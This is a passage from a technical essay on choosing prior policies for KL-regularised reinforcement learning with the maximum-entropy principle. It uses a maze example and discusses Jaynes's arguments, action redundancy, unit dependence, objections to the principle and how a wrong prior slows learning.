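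Weak information also changes the result only slightly. In Jaynes's 1968 example, an impurity atom can occupy many possible sites in a crystal, and X-ray experiments show a moderate preference for some of them, 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Jaynes uses the maximum-entropy distribution to estimate a probability of 0.48 that the atom reflects a passing neutron, compared with 0.50 under a uniform distribution. If the preference were 0.95, the estimate would be 0.09.

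### Priors for the maze

Suppose the designer knows that east is the right move in 4% of cells and has no information about the other moves. Suppose also that the prior probability of a move should equal the proportion of cells in which it is right, an assumption that the next section examines. Then f is 1 for east and 0 for the other moves, and its average must be 0.04. North, south and west have the same value of f, so they get equal probabilities, which makes the prior 0.04 for east and 0.32 for each of the others. The multiplier is ln(0.04/0.32), or −2.08, and its magnitude was east's handicap at β = 1.

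The result is the same if the designer knows only that east is right in at most 4% of cells, because entropy rises as the probability of east moves towards 0.25, and 0.04 is the highest value allowed. Knowing only that east is right in at least 1% of cells has no effect, because the uniform distribution already meets that constraint.

If east is never the correct move, the constraint sets its probability to zero, and maximizing entropy gives the other three moves one third each. The result is an action mask with a uniform distribution over the remaining moves.

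The maximum-entropy principle can also use knowledge about the amount of harm. Suppose four actions have harm scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the designer wants the default policy to have a mean harm of 0.4. The principle makes each action's probability proportional to e^(−μh), where h is its harm score and the required mean determines μ. Here μ is 0.58, so each extra point of harm multiplies the probability by about 0.56.

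| Mean harm | Each harmless action | Harm 1 | Harm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.365 | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.453 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform distribution already has a mean of 1.0, so requiring that mean leaves it unchanged. Requiring a mean of zero masks both harmful actions, because the mean can be zero only if neither has any probability.

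The principle also rules out priors that add claims the designer has no reason to make. If the designer knows only the 4% figure, a prior that gives north 0.48 and south and west 0.24 each agrees with that figure but favors north without a reason. Its entropy is 1.17, compared with 1.22 for the maximum-entropy prior. Jaynes has a more direct argument against it. His basic requirement is that two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior probabilities. Swapping the labels "north" and "south" would not change what the designer knows, so it should not change the probabilities either, which means north and south must have equal probabilities.

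The label argument settles cases in which the information does not distinguish between several actions. It does not determine the numbers 0.365, 0.205 and 0.065, because actions with different harm scores are not interchangeable. To get those numbers, the designer needs a reason to maximise entropy in particular, and there are three well-known ones.

### Counting arrangements

*Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1995; Fox and colleagues cite the 2003 edition) includes an argument that Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes in 1962. In this argument, the designer divides the total probability into 100 pieces worth 0.01 each and throws them blindfolded into four equal boxes, one for each move. If the box for east does not hold exactly four pieces, the result conflicts with the designer's information, so the designer empties the boxes and starts again. The prior is the most likely of the results that fit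 the information.

The number of ways to obtain n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ pieces in the boxes is

W = 100! / (n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄!)

The split 32, 32, 32 and 4 can arise in about 260 times as many ways as 48, 24, 24 and 4. With 1,000 pieces in the same proportions, the ratio is about 3 × 10²⁴. As the number of pieces N grows, (1/N) log W approaches the entropy of the proportions, so the most likely result is the one with the highest entropy. This derivation obtains entropy by counting, without using any concept of uncertainty or information.

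In his 1968 paper, Jaynes applies the same formula to real frequencies. When an experiment is repeated many times, far more of the result sequences that satisfy the constraints have the maximum-entropy frequencies than any other set of frequencies. But he says this does not prove that those frequencies will occur. They are overwhelmingly the most likely only if the designer's information includes every constraint that operates in the experiment.

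Wallis's argument also depends on the boxes being equal. If the box for north were twice as wide, the most likely result would give north twice the share of south. The argument therefore assumes, without showing, that the actions should start out equally likely. Given that assumption, it explains why the designer should measure spread by entropy rather than another formula.

### Consistency requirements

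John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different route in 1980. Instead of defending entropy directly, they listed conditions that any sensible method should meet when it turns constraints into a distribution, and proved that only one method meets them all. Put informally, their conditions are:

- the method gives a single answer;
- the answer does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the outcomes;
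- separate information about two independent systems gives the same answer whether one treats the systems separately or together;
- information about one subset of outcomes does not change the relative probabilities within another subset.

The method that survives is to minimise the KL divergence from a starting distribution, which amounts to maximising entropy when that distribution is uniform.

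The third condition excludes another reasonable method that Jaynes considers in his textbook, which is to choose the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Suppose the agent picks a speed as well as a direction, and the designer knows that east is right 4% of the time and that moving fast is right 30% of the time. Maximum entropy gives a fast move east a probability of 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.012. The sum-of-squares method gives it zero. It would mask a combination of actions that the designer's information doesn't rule out, only because the designer put both choices into one table.

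Maximum entropy avoids this by treating the two choices as independent unless there is information linking them. Jaynes explicitly argues that one should not assume correlations without information about them. But lacking that information does not rule out a correlation. For example, doors might be easier to get through slowly, in which case 0.012 is too high.

The uniqueness proof depends on this point. Suppose the third condition applied only when the designer knew that the two choices were independent. Each joint probability would then be a product, p(direction) × p(speed), and the sum of squares would be the product of the two separate sums. Minimising that product would give the same answer as minimising each sum separately, so the sum-of-squares method would also pass, as would methods based on other Rényi entropies. The axioms therefore single out Shannon's entropy only for a designer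 who accepts independence as the right default in the absence of information. This default is often convenient, because the alternative is to specify a correlation for every pair of choices.

### Guarding against the worst case

Flemming Topsøe, and later Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid (2004), treated the choice of a distribution as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities, an opponent picks the true frequencies from those that meet the constraints, and the forecaster loses −log p(a) whenever a occurs. This logarithmic loss, or log loss, is small when the forecaster gave a high probability to what happened and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

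By the identity used earlier, the average loss under the maximum-entropy distribution p\*, −Σ q(a) log p\*(a), equals H(p\*) whatever frequencies q the opponent picks. If the forecaster announces any other distribution p, the opponent can pick p\* as the true frequencies, making the average loss H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p), which is larger. So p\* has the smallest worst-case loss.

In the maze, the prior with 0.32 on each of the other moves has an average loss of 1.22 no matter how the remaining 96% of cells divide among north, south and west. The prior that favours north has a loss of 0.83 if north is right in all of those cells, but 1.50 if south is. Favouring north without evidence therefore raises the worst-case loss for a gain the designer has no reason to expect.

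Another loss function can give a different prior. Under the Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors, the worst-case method minimises the sum of squared probabilities. For the harm scores above and a mean of 0.4, it gives 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, which is close to the maximum-entropy result. For a mean of 0.1, it gives 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 and 0, which masks the most harmful action even though the constraint allows it a positive probability.

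A designer of a prior policy has a particular reason to prefer log loss. For an agent that always takes the right action, the information cost is −log ρ(a|s), and its average over the cells of the maze is the prior's log loss. If the designer's information is about how often each move is right, the maximum-entropy prior therefore minimises the largest average penalty that a perfect agent could face at a given β. This guarantee does not limit how long the agent takes to learn or how much damage it does while learning.

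### Starting from a distribution that is not uniform

Sometimes the designer already has a default and then learns something new. Suppose an earlier controller moved north with probability 0.5, south and west with 0.2 each, and east with 0.1, and there were good reasons for favouring north. The designer then learns that east is right in only 4% of cells. Maximising entropy under that constraint alone would give each of the other three moves a probability of 0.32, removing the preference for north.

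Minimum relative entropy keeps it. The designer chooses the distribution p with the smallest KL(p‖ρ₀), where ρ₀ is the old default, among those that meet the new constraints. The derivation is the same as before except that ρ₀ now appears in front:

p(a) = ρ₀(a) exp( Σ λ_k f_k(a) ) / Z

In the example, the probability of east falls to 0.04 and the other probabilities rise in proportion, to 0.533 for north and 0.213 each for south and west. When ρ₀ is uniform, the result is the maximum-entropy distribution.

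For continuous actions, the designer has to choose a starting distribution even when there is no earlier controller. Suppose a motor can run at any speed from 0 to 10. A default that is uniform over speed puts half its probability below 5, but one that is uniform over kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed, puts only a quarter there. Jaynes shows that the entropy of a continuous distribution makes sense only relative to a reference density m(x), and that without other information the maximum-entropy distribution is m(x) itself. He regarded the choice of m(x) as the main gap in the principle. He proposed finding changes to the problem, such as a change of units, that don't affect what a person knows, and requiring that they don't affect the prior either.

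The formula for p(a) has the same form as the G-learning policy, ρ(a|s) exp(−βG(s,a)) / Z(s), which is the case with one constrained function, G, and a multiplier of −β. At the door, with a prior of 0.04 on east and β = 4, the agent goes east with probability 0.69 and the average G is 1.31. Someone who started from the same prior and knew only that average would infer the same probabilities. In inference, the average is known and determines the multiplier, while in G-learning the designer sets β, which determines the average.

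Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2020), in *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*, build on this similarity by treating optimisation as inference. They prove that as the weight on the objective grows, the objective's expected value falls steadily whatever the starting distribution, but entropy is guaranteed to fall steadily only if the starting distribution is uniform. In the door example, the policy's entropy first rises from 1.22 at β = 0 to its maximum of 1.39 at β = 2.08, where all four moves are equally likely, and then falls, reaching 0.95 at β = 4. An agent with an informative prior can therefore become less decisive for a while as evidence against the prior gains weight.

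### Where the constraints come from

The mathematics does not determine which constraints the designer should use. Jaynes states that the user must make sure the equations include all the relevant information, and that only agreement with experiment can show whether they do. *Entropic Inference and the Foundations of Physics* (Caticha, 2012) lists, among other pitfalls, that the method cannot repair flawed information or supply what is missing.

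One commenter in *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an online discussion, objects that the method only repackages the subjectivity of choosing a prior. In the commenter's example, someone applies the principle using only the mean of a list of die rolls. The list contains much more information than its mean, and using the share of sixes instead would give a different distribution. The objection is fair when the full data are available, because ignoring the rest of the list breaks the rule to use everything known. It is weaker when the designer has only an average.

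Caticha also warns that sample averages are not expected values. Suppose the designer has inspected only 23 cells and found no doors. If they enter the observed frequency as a constraint, east gets probability zero and the soft prior becomes a mask. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r successes in n trials, instead gives 1/25, or 0.04, the figure used throughout these examples. The rule follows from Bayes's theorem if every value of the unknown proportion is equally likely at first. Jaynes accepts that starting point when one already knows that both outcomes are possible, and the designer of the maze knows that doors exist.

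More information gives a more specific prior. Suppose a second designer also knows that half the cells lie along an outer wall, where no door is possible, and that the agent can recognise these cells. All the doors are then in the other half, where east is correct 8% of the time. This designer would mask east along the outer wall and give it a probability of 0.08 elsewhere, with about 0.307 for each other move. This known fact, rather than a hunch, lowers the average entropy from 1.22 to 1.19.

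Adding a constraint that the prior already satisfies doesn't change the prior. If the first designer learned that north and south are right equally often, the prior would still give each 0.32, and the new constraint's multiplier would be zero. If the constraints contradict each other, no distribution can meet them all. A designer who entered 4% for east and 30% for each of the other three moves would get no answer, because the total is 94% instead of 100%, and would have to look for the mistake.

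A missing constraint is harder to notice, because the method still gives an answer. Jaynes's example is the work of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. By 1900, calculations equivalent to maximising entropy were giving wrong heat capacities for real substances, and the measured entropy was always lower than predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory. In the maze, the designer could compare the prior with the routes of a trained agent. If north were the right move in 60% of cells rather than 32%, the designer would have left out some regularity of the maze and could include it in the next prior.

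## Does the maximum-entropy argument apply to actions?

Jaynes stated the maximum-entropy principle as a rule for beliefs about facts, such as how a die will land. Fox and colleagues applied it to actions, which an agent chooses rather than discovers. A designer who sets a prior policy this way therefore has to decide what the probabilities describe and which possibilities to list.

### Choosing as a form of inference

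One answer is that choosing an action is itself a kind of inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, develops this view from the artificial event described earlier, that every step is "optimal". In the notation used here, a step with cost c is optimal with probability exp(−βc), and Bayes's rule gives

p(a | s, optimal from now on) ∝ ρ(a|s) × p(optimal from now on | s, a)

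In a deterministic environment without discounting, the last factor is exp(−βG(s,a)), so the result is the G-learning policy. On this reading, ρ is a prior and the exponentiated reward is a likelihood, so Jaynes's principle should apply to ρ as it does to other priors. This reading is still used, for example in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which derives a training objective from it.

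But nobody has observed that the steps are optimal. At the door, with a prior of 0.04 on east, increasing β from 1 to 4 raises the probability of going east from 0.10 to 0.69, although the agent has learned nothing about the maze. Levine writes that ρ "does not denote the probability of an optimal action", and Centa and Preux say that it resembles a teacher's policy rather than a Bayesian prior.

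*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which the formula's probabilities are far from the agent's beliefs about which action is best. An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The others pay slightly less than 1. The second action has an even chance of being the best, but its expected reward is 0, and the formula uses only the expectation. With ten actions and a uniform prior, the formula gives the second action a probability of 0.04 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 4. Trying the second action once would reveal what it pays, but the agent becomes less likely to try it as β grows.

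The paper's remedy is K-learning, which averages exp(βQ) over all the values the agent thinks Q might have, instead of exponentiating the average Q. A possible large gain then counts for more than an equally likely large loss. In the example, K-learning gives the second action a probability of 0.13 at β = 1 and 0.75 at β = 4. Its total reward is on average at most 2.2 below that of an agent that knew the answer from the start, compared with a shortfall of 1.5 for the best possible strategy. Soft Q-learning's shortfall grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. K-learning also worked on far larger grids than soft Q-learning in a task where the agent finds the only reward by moving right at every step.

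O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that methods based on the inference reading perform very well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and that the "probabilities" can serve as dummy variables in a derivation. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2021) take the reading more literally. In *Entropy Regularised Deterministic Optimal Control*, they call the optimal policy a belief produced from a prior policy by a Bayesian-type update. This describes the algebra correctly, but when a probability rises because the designer raised β, the change doesn't reflect evidence. A rule about what to believe on the evidence therefore gives no reason to start from one ρ rather than another.

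### Beliefs about the task and about the best action

The maximum-entropy principle applies more clearly when the unknown is the task itself. In *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) study a learner with records of experts who knew something the records omit. For instance, a teacher may adapt to each pupil's learning style, while the records show only the lessons and the pupil's grades. Many distributions over learning styles could explain the same records. Among those that fit the records to within a set tolerance, their method, ExPerior, selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from an uninformative starting distribution. With a new pupil, the learner draws a style from this distribution, teaches accordingly for one episode, updates the distribution by Bayes's rule and draws again. ExPerior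 did better than imitation alone, learning from scratch and existing combinations of the two.

A pupil has a learning style whether or not anyone knows it, and each lesson provides evidence about it. Balazadeh and colleagues also treat the true distribution as a fact about the pupils the learner may meet, so the estimated prior can be right or wrong. In the maze, the equivalent is a distribution over possible maps. If a bump always reveals a wall, the probability of a door in that cell drops to zero after one bump, but a prior policy that gives east a probability of 0.04 does not change.

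From a distribution over maps, the designer can work out how likely each move is to be the best one in a given cell, and can use that probability as ρ(a|s). The 4% figure was one such probability. Before learning begins, ρ is a belief about a fact, namely which move is best, and maximum entropy applies to it in the ordinary way. O'Donoghue and colleagues give a reason to keep such a policy soft. If the policy gives zero probability to an action that might be best, the KL divergence from the true probabilities of being best to the policy is infinite.

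Even so, a belief about the best action is an imperfect default. In an open cell, north and west may be equally good, and the designer has to split the probability between them. The belief also doesn't depend on how bad a mistake is, since east is the best action in 4% of cells whether a failed try wastes one step or ten.

The belief reading has a larger difficulty once the agent starts learning. Suppose the agent becomes certain that east is better than every other move by a tenth of a step. Its belief that east is best should then be 1, but at β = 1 the policy formula still gives east a probability of only 0.044. The belief reading can therefore justify the starting distribution, but not how the policy later changes.

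### Two buttons for north

The maximum-entropy distribution depends on the list of possibilities. Suppose the designer leaves the maze unchanged but gives the agent a second button that also moves it north. A uniform distribution over the five buttons gives each 1/5, so north's share rises from 1/4 to 2/5. If east must have probability 0.04, each of the other four buttons gets 0.24, and north gets 0.48 in total. This is the same prior that was rejected in the previous section for favouring north without a reason.

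With a prior policy, the designer can correct this by giving the two north buttons a prior of 1/8 each. Both have the same G, so together they contribute (1/8 + 1/8) exp(−βG) to the soft minimum, the same as a single button with a prior of 1/4. An entropy bonus has no prior ρ to split between duplicates, so it rewards the agent for spreading its choices over them.

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) tested this in a grid of four rooms. The agent started at the bottom right and had 100 steps to reach a goal at the top left. Its actions were up, left, down and n copies of "right". As n grew, soft actor-critic stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal. Their method rewards the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. In a deterministic environment, this amounts to replacing π(a|s) in the bonus with the total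 probability of all actions that lead to the same state. The agent finds these duplicates by learning to predict which action took it from one state to the next. With this method, the agent reached the goal.

In simulated robot tasks, the method helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. It also replaces the list of actions with a list of states, and someone must decide which states count as different. In a maze cell with walls to the east and west, trying to move in either direction leaves the agent where it is, so the method would treat both moves as a single action. An even split would then give a probability of 1/3 each to going north, going south and staying put.

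### States with many actions

The number of actions matters even without duplicates. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) show in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* that an entropy bonus draws an agent towards states with more actions. In their simplest example, the agent first chooses between two actions. One leads straight to the end, and the other leads to a second state with n actions, all of which lead to the end. There is no discounting, and both routes earn the same total reward. But the agent can collect a bonus of (log n)/β in the second state by choosing uniformly at random, so it takes the direct route with probability only 1/(n + 1), or 0.10 when n is 9.

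A decoupled regulariser addresses this by dividing the entropy in each state by its largest possible value, log n. The second state is then worth 1/β for every n above 1. The direct route's probability becomes 1/3 and no longer depends on n, but the agent still prefers the branch that offers a further choice.

A KL penalty towards a uniform prior restores an even split. If ρ gives each of the n later actions probability 1/n, an agent that chooses among them uniformly at random incurs no penalty and earns no bonus. The second state is then worth zero, so each first move has probability 1/2.

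This doesn't make a uniform prior neutral in general. Suppose that only one of the nine later actions reaches the end and the other eight are ruinous. Under the KL penalty, the agent now incurs a penalty of (log 9)/β for singling out the good action, so it takes the direct route nine times in ten. Under an entropy bonus, it gains nothing from the eight actions it has to avoid, so it takes the direct route half the time. The table gives the probability of the direct route in both cases.

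| Method | All nine later actions good | One good, eight ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| KL penalty towards a uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If a designer knew which eight actions were ruinous, masking them would bring the last figure back to 0.50. A uniform prior over a long list of mostly useless actions therefore affects behaviour, even if the designer meant it to express ignorance.

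Loops make the entropy bonus a bigger problem. In a second example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, one action leaves a state and n others return to it. If each step has a reward of −1 and β = 1, the agent leaves with probability 0.63 on each step when there is one loop and 0.26 when there are two. With three loops the values diverge, because the entropy bonus for wandering exceeds the step penalty, as in the earlier maze with nine moves. Under a KL penalty towards the uniform prior, the probability of leaving is 0.72 with three loops and stays above 0.63 however many loops there are.

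Their experiments compared decoupled entropy with ordinary entropy. One task used a grid in which each extra dimension adds two actions. At a fixed temperature, ordinary soft Q-learning took extremely long to reach the goal in more than six dimensions, while the decoupled version stayed fairly close to the shortest path. In a drug-design task, the agent builds a molecule from fragments, and the number of available actions depends on what it has built so far. The decoupled version had a higher median reward there than both ordinary soft Q-learning and a generative flow network, which other researchers had used for this task. On simulated robots with a fixed temperature, it did as well as the ordinary version or better. None of these experiments included a KL penalty towards a uniform prior.

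### Changes of units

With continuous actions, the choice of units has a similar effect. The entropy of a continuous distribution is −∫ p(a) log p(a) da, and multiplying every action by k adds log k to the entropy. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose acceleration is converted from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared. The acceleration values become about 11,800 times as large and the entropy rises by 9.4, although the robot moves as before.

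Whether this matters depends on how the agent uses the entropy. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* that a fixed rescaling only adds a constant to the entropy, which leaves its gradient unchanged. An agent that adds an entropy term only to its policy update is therefore unaffected. But soft Q-learning includes future entropy bonuses in its values, so the agent would gain an extra 9.4/β for each step it adds to an episode.

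The usual rule for setting the temperature in soft actor-critic also depends on units. It sets the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions. If a one-dimensional action has to lie between −0.005 and 0.005, its entropy cannot exceed log 0.01, about −4.6. The policy then cannot reach the target of −1, so the temperature rises without limit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem with empowerment, an objective that rewards an agent for its influence on future states. The agent can increase the entropy of its actions, and with it the objective, by making the actions larger.

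Other changes of scale also affect the gradient. Many controllers draw an unbounded number from a bell curve and squash it into the permitted range. If the designer measures entropy before the squashing, the bonus rewards a wide spread and has no direct effect on the average action. If the designer measures it afterwards, the bonus also pulls the average towards the middle of the range. A study by He and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated leg with 80 muscles and a simulated dog, with three training runs per condition.

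| Entropy bonus | Leg: actions near a limit | Leg: return | Dog: actions near a limit | Dog: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before squashing | 71% | 13,829 | 46% | 471 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 | 24% | 464 |
| Measured after squashing | 19% | 15,539 | 5% | 594 |

"Near a limit" means within 5% of the end of the range. The results depend on the task. For the leg, return was highest without any bonus, and for the dog, it was highest with the bonus measured after squashing. Maximum entropy gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

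Applying Jaynes's remedy of a reference density to a policy π means penalizing its KL divergence from the prior policy ρ. A change of units multiplies the densities of π and ρ by the same factor, so their ratio and the penalty stay the same. The penalty also stays the same if the designer describes a motor by its kinetic energy instead of its speed.

The designer still has to choose ρ, and Jaynes's symmetry argument works well for the buttons. If the designer doesn't know how the maze is oriented, turning it by 90 degrees makes no difference, which supports giving each direction a probability of 1/4. Swapping the two north buttons also makes no difference, which supports dividing north's 1/4 equally between them, so that each gets 1/8.

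Symmetry is less help in choosing a default policy for a motor's speed. A designer who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the right speed could require the default to stay the same when speeds are rescaled, which gives a density proportional to 1/speed. But the total probability is then infinite unless the designer also sets a lowest speed, and the probability of slow speeds depends heavily on that limit.

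### Single moves or whole routes

A designer can maximise the entropy of each action or of the whole route. If the branching example had two later actions instead of nine, there would be three routes to the end.

| Default | Direct route | Each longer route | Entropy of first move | Entropy of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over moves | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Uniform over routes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

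In a deterministic environment, the entropy of the route equals the expected sum of the entropies of the moves. To maximise that sum, the agent chooses its first move less evenly, so that it more often reaches a state where it has another choice to make. This explains the 1/(n + 1) in the example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, where the entropy bonus makes the agent equally likely to take each of the n + 1 routes.

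Levine assumes a uniform action prior and leaves it out of the derivation as a constant. This does not affect the result if every state has the same number of actions and every route has the same length. It does change the result in the branching example, because a uniform prior gives the direct route a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/(2n).

Someone with no idea which option is best could reasonably choose either row of the table, because the principle gives the first row when the options are moves and the second when they are routes.

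A prior over single moves is more practical than one over whole routes. To spread an agent evenly over routes, the designer has to make the probability of each move proportional to the number of routes that continue from it. Counting those routes requires a map, which a learning agent lacks. In a maze with loops, the number is also infinite unless the designer limits route length. A prior over moves requires no such counting, and G-learning uses this form.

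But some knowledge is about whole routes. For example, a designer may know that good routes through a maze include two bumps on average, but not where they occur. The maximum-entropy distribution then multiplies a route's weight by the same factor for each bump. Converting this distribution into probabilities for single moves again requires a map.

If a move can end in several places, the entropy of the route also includes the environment's randomness, so an agent could raise that entropy by going where the outcomes of its moves are least predictable. Baram and colleagues leave the environment's contribution out of their bonus because it is undesirable for control.

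Conditioning a whole route on optimality also makes lucky outcomes look more likely, which can make an agent reckless. Suppose one action always costs 1, while another costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability. At β = 1, conditioning on optimality treats the gamble as if it cost −log(½ + ½e^(−10)), or 0.69, although its average cost is 5. If the environment's probabilities are held fixed, as in the constrained version described earlier, they cancel out of Levine's objective, leaving the expected reward and the policy's entropy at each step.

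### Older objections to the principle

In 1971, long before maximum entropy was used in reinforcement learning, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that it can conflict with the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a motor has six speed settings, and the designer starts with a uniform distribution, 0.167 for each. The designer expects to learn soon that the best setting averages either 2.5 or 4.5, with equal probability. By the calculation for the die in the previous section, the maximum-entropy probability of setting 1 will be 0.347 if the average is 2.5 and 0.054 if it is 4.5. These probabilities average 0.20, but by the rules of probability they should average 0.167, the current probability. Friedman and Shimony showed that the designer could avoid such conflicts only by being certain beforehand that the average is 3.5.

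Defenders of the principle reply that a statement about an average is a constraint on a distribution, not an event to condition on, so the averaging rule doesn't apply. Their reply matters only if ρ is a belief, because the laws of probability don't restrict how a designer changes a default. A designer who reads ρ as the probability that each action is best should heed the objection by starting from the average of the two distributions. The conflict doesn't always arise in the maze. For example, if the designer expected to learn that east is right in either 4% or 46% of cells, with equal probability, the two resulting priors would average 0.25 for every move.

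Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the maximum-entropy distribution can depend on how one divides up the possibilities, even when every division satisfies the same constraints. The two north buttons are an example. For beliefs, people usually respond by relying on known symmetries. Designers of agents can often do better, because they can press both buttons and see whether the effects are the same.

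The previous section's point about independence comes from Jos Uffink's 1995 criticism. Without the independence assumption, other measures also qualify, including Tsallis entropy, which Mohammadpour and colleagues discuss as an alternative to Shannon's. When its parameter is set to 2, a common choice, maximising Tsallis entropy is the same as the sum-of-squares method, which can produce masks.

Independence is also a stronger assumption for actions than for beliefs. Someone who assumes, for lack of information, that 80 muscles are independent has no effect on the muscles. But a default policy that treats them as independent contracts each muscle without regard to the others, and many of the forces may cancel out. For bodies of this kind, He and colleagues mention exploration methods that add correlated noise across muscles. A defender of maximum entropy would say that a designer who knows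 that muscles work in groups should include this as a constraint. But a designer who doesn't know it would still get a default that moves the body poorly.

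## How a wrong prior slows or distorts learning

A prior policy is wrong in a state if it gives the best action there a low probability. The maze prior with 0.04 on east is wrong in every cell where a door makes east the best move. Such an error can do four kinds of damage:

- lasting bias, when β is fixed and the agent keeps taking worse actions even after it has learned their true costs;
- slow discovery, when the agent draws its trial actions from the prior and takes a long time to reach the best one;
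- permanent exclusion, when the prior gives the best action a probability of zero;
- unstable training, when the prior is so confident in other actions that the penalty swamps the task's own costs.

### The excess cost at a fixed β

Even an agent with perfect estimates pays for a wrong prior if β is fixed, and a short argument limits how much. Let π\* be the best policy for the task alone, which always takes action a\* in a given state, and let π_β be the policy that minimises task cost plus penalty. Write C(π) for a policy's expected discounted task cost and D(π) for its expected discounted sum of KL divergences from the prior. Because π_β minimises the total,

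C(π_β) + (1/β) D(π_β) ≤ C(π\*) + (1/β) D(π\*)

D(π_β) is never negative, so we can drop it from the left side. On the right, π\* puts all its probability on a\*, so its divergence in each state is log(1/ρ(a\*|s)). Rearranging gives

C(π_β) − C(π\*) ≤ (1/β) E[ Σ γ^t log(1/ρ(a\*|s_t)) ]

where the average is over the states that π\* visits. The left side is the agent's excess task cost.

At γ = 0.95, the discount factors add up to 20. With β = 4 and a prior of 0.04 on the best action at every step, the limit is 20 × ln(1/0.04)/4, or about 16.1. With a uniform prior over four actions, it is about 6.9. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* states the same limit for uniform priors.

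In the maze, the prior is wrong only at the doors. If the best route meets doors in 4% of its cells, and elsewhere the best action is one of the other moves, each with a prior of 0.32, the average of log(1/ρ) is 1.22. This is the log loss from the maximum-entropy calculation, and the resulting limit is 6.1. A prior can therefore be badly wrong in a few places and still have a lower limit than the uniform prior.

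These figures are upper limits, not predictions. The argument ignores the penalty that π_β itself incurs, and it takes no account of how much worse the other actions are. For comparison, suppose the agent faces the same choice at every step, and each of the three inferior actions costs more than the best one by a fixed gap. The policy formula then gives the exact excess cost at β = 4:

| Gap in cost | Prior of 0.04 on the best action | Uniform prior |
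|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

The largest excess under the wrong prior is 8.3, at a gap of about 0.67, which is roughly half the limit. When the gap is small, the agent nearly always chooses wrongly but loses little each time. When it is large, the difference in cost outweighs the prior. The worst cases lie in between, where the gap is close to the handicap the prior imposes (2.08/4, or 0.52).

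Guarantees about learning can hide this bias. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that a stronger penalty changes the objective used to measure success. If the penalty is strong enough, the prior may already be accurate enough by that measure without any data. *Sharp Sample Complexity* shows that if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the untrained prior scores within βH³/8 of the best penalised policy on this objective, where H = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1, however badly the prior performs the task.

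### Waiting for the best action

The excess-cost limit holds for an agent that already knows the true values. An agent that is still learning them by drawing actions from the prior needs, on average, 1/ρ visits to a state before it has tried an action with prior probability ρ once. That is 4 visits under the uniform prior, 25 at a probability of 0.04 and 1,000 at 0.001. At 0.04, about one agent in twenty will still not have tried the action after 73 visits.

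The waits multiply when a reward depends on several correct actions in a row. An agent rewarded only after three correct moves, each with a prior of 0.04, needs 15,625 attempts on average, compared with 64 under the uniform prior. If it could check each move separately and keep the correct ones, it would need about 75 tries.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The model writes a sequence of N symbols, each chosen from k options, and earns a reward only if the whole sequence is correct. The paper proves that the number of rewards the model has to observe grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability that the starting model gives to the correct sequence, and that no algorithm does substantially better in the worst case. If the starting model is no better than chance, α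 is k^(−N), so the number of rewards needed grows exponentially with N. Giving a reward after each correct symbol reduces this to linear growth.

A wrong prior has a different effect on an agent that holds beliefs about its options and updates them by Bayes's rule. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) considers a learner that puts almost all its belief on one wrong option. It derives the minimum regret (the total loss compared with always choosing the best option) that the learner must accumulate to identify the best option with a given confidence. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the learner's initial odds against the best option. Cutting the initial belief in that option tenfold therefore adds a fixed amount to the minimum, whereas it multiplies an agent's average waiting time by ten. The paper's example of a wrong prior is a drug-dosing model fitted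 to the general population, which misleads doctors about patients who lack the enzyme DPD.

Regret can be far above this minimum if the learner stops testing alternatives. *EUBRL* (2025) constructs a two-option problem with a prior that is confidently wrong. The agent explores where it is uncertain, but the prior makes it so certain that it will probably keep choosing the worse option.

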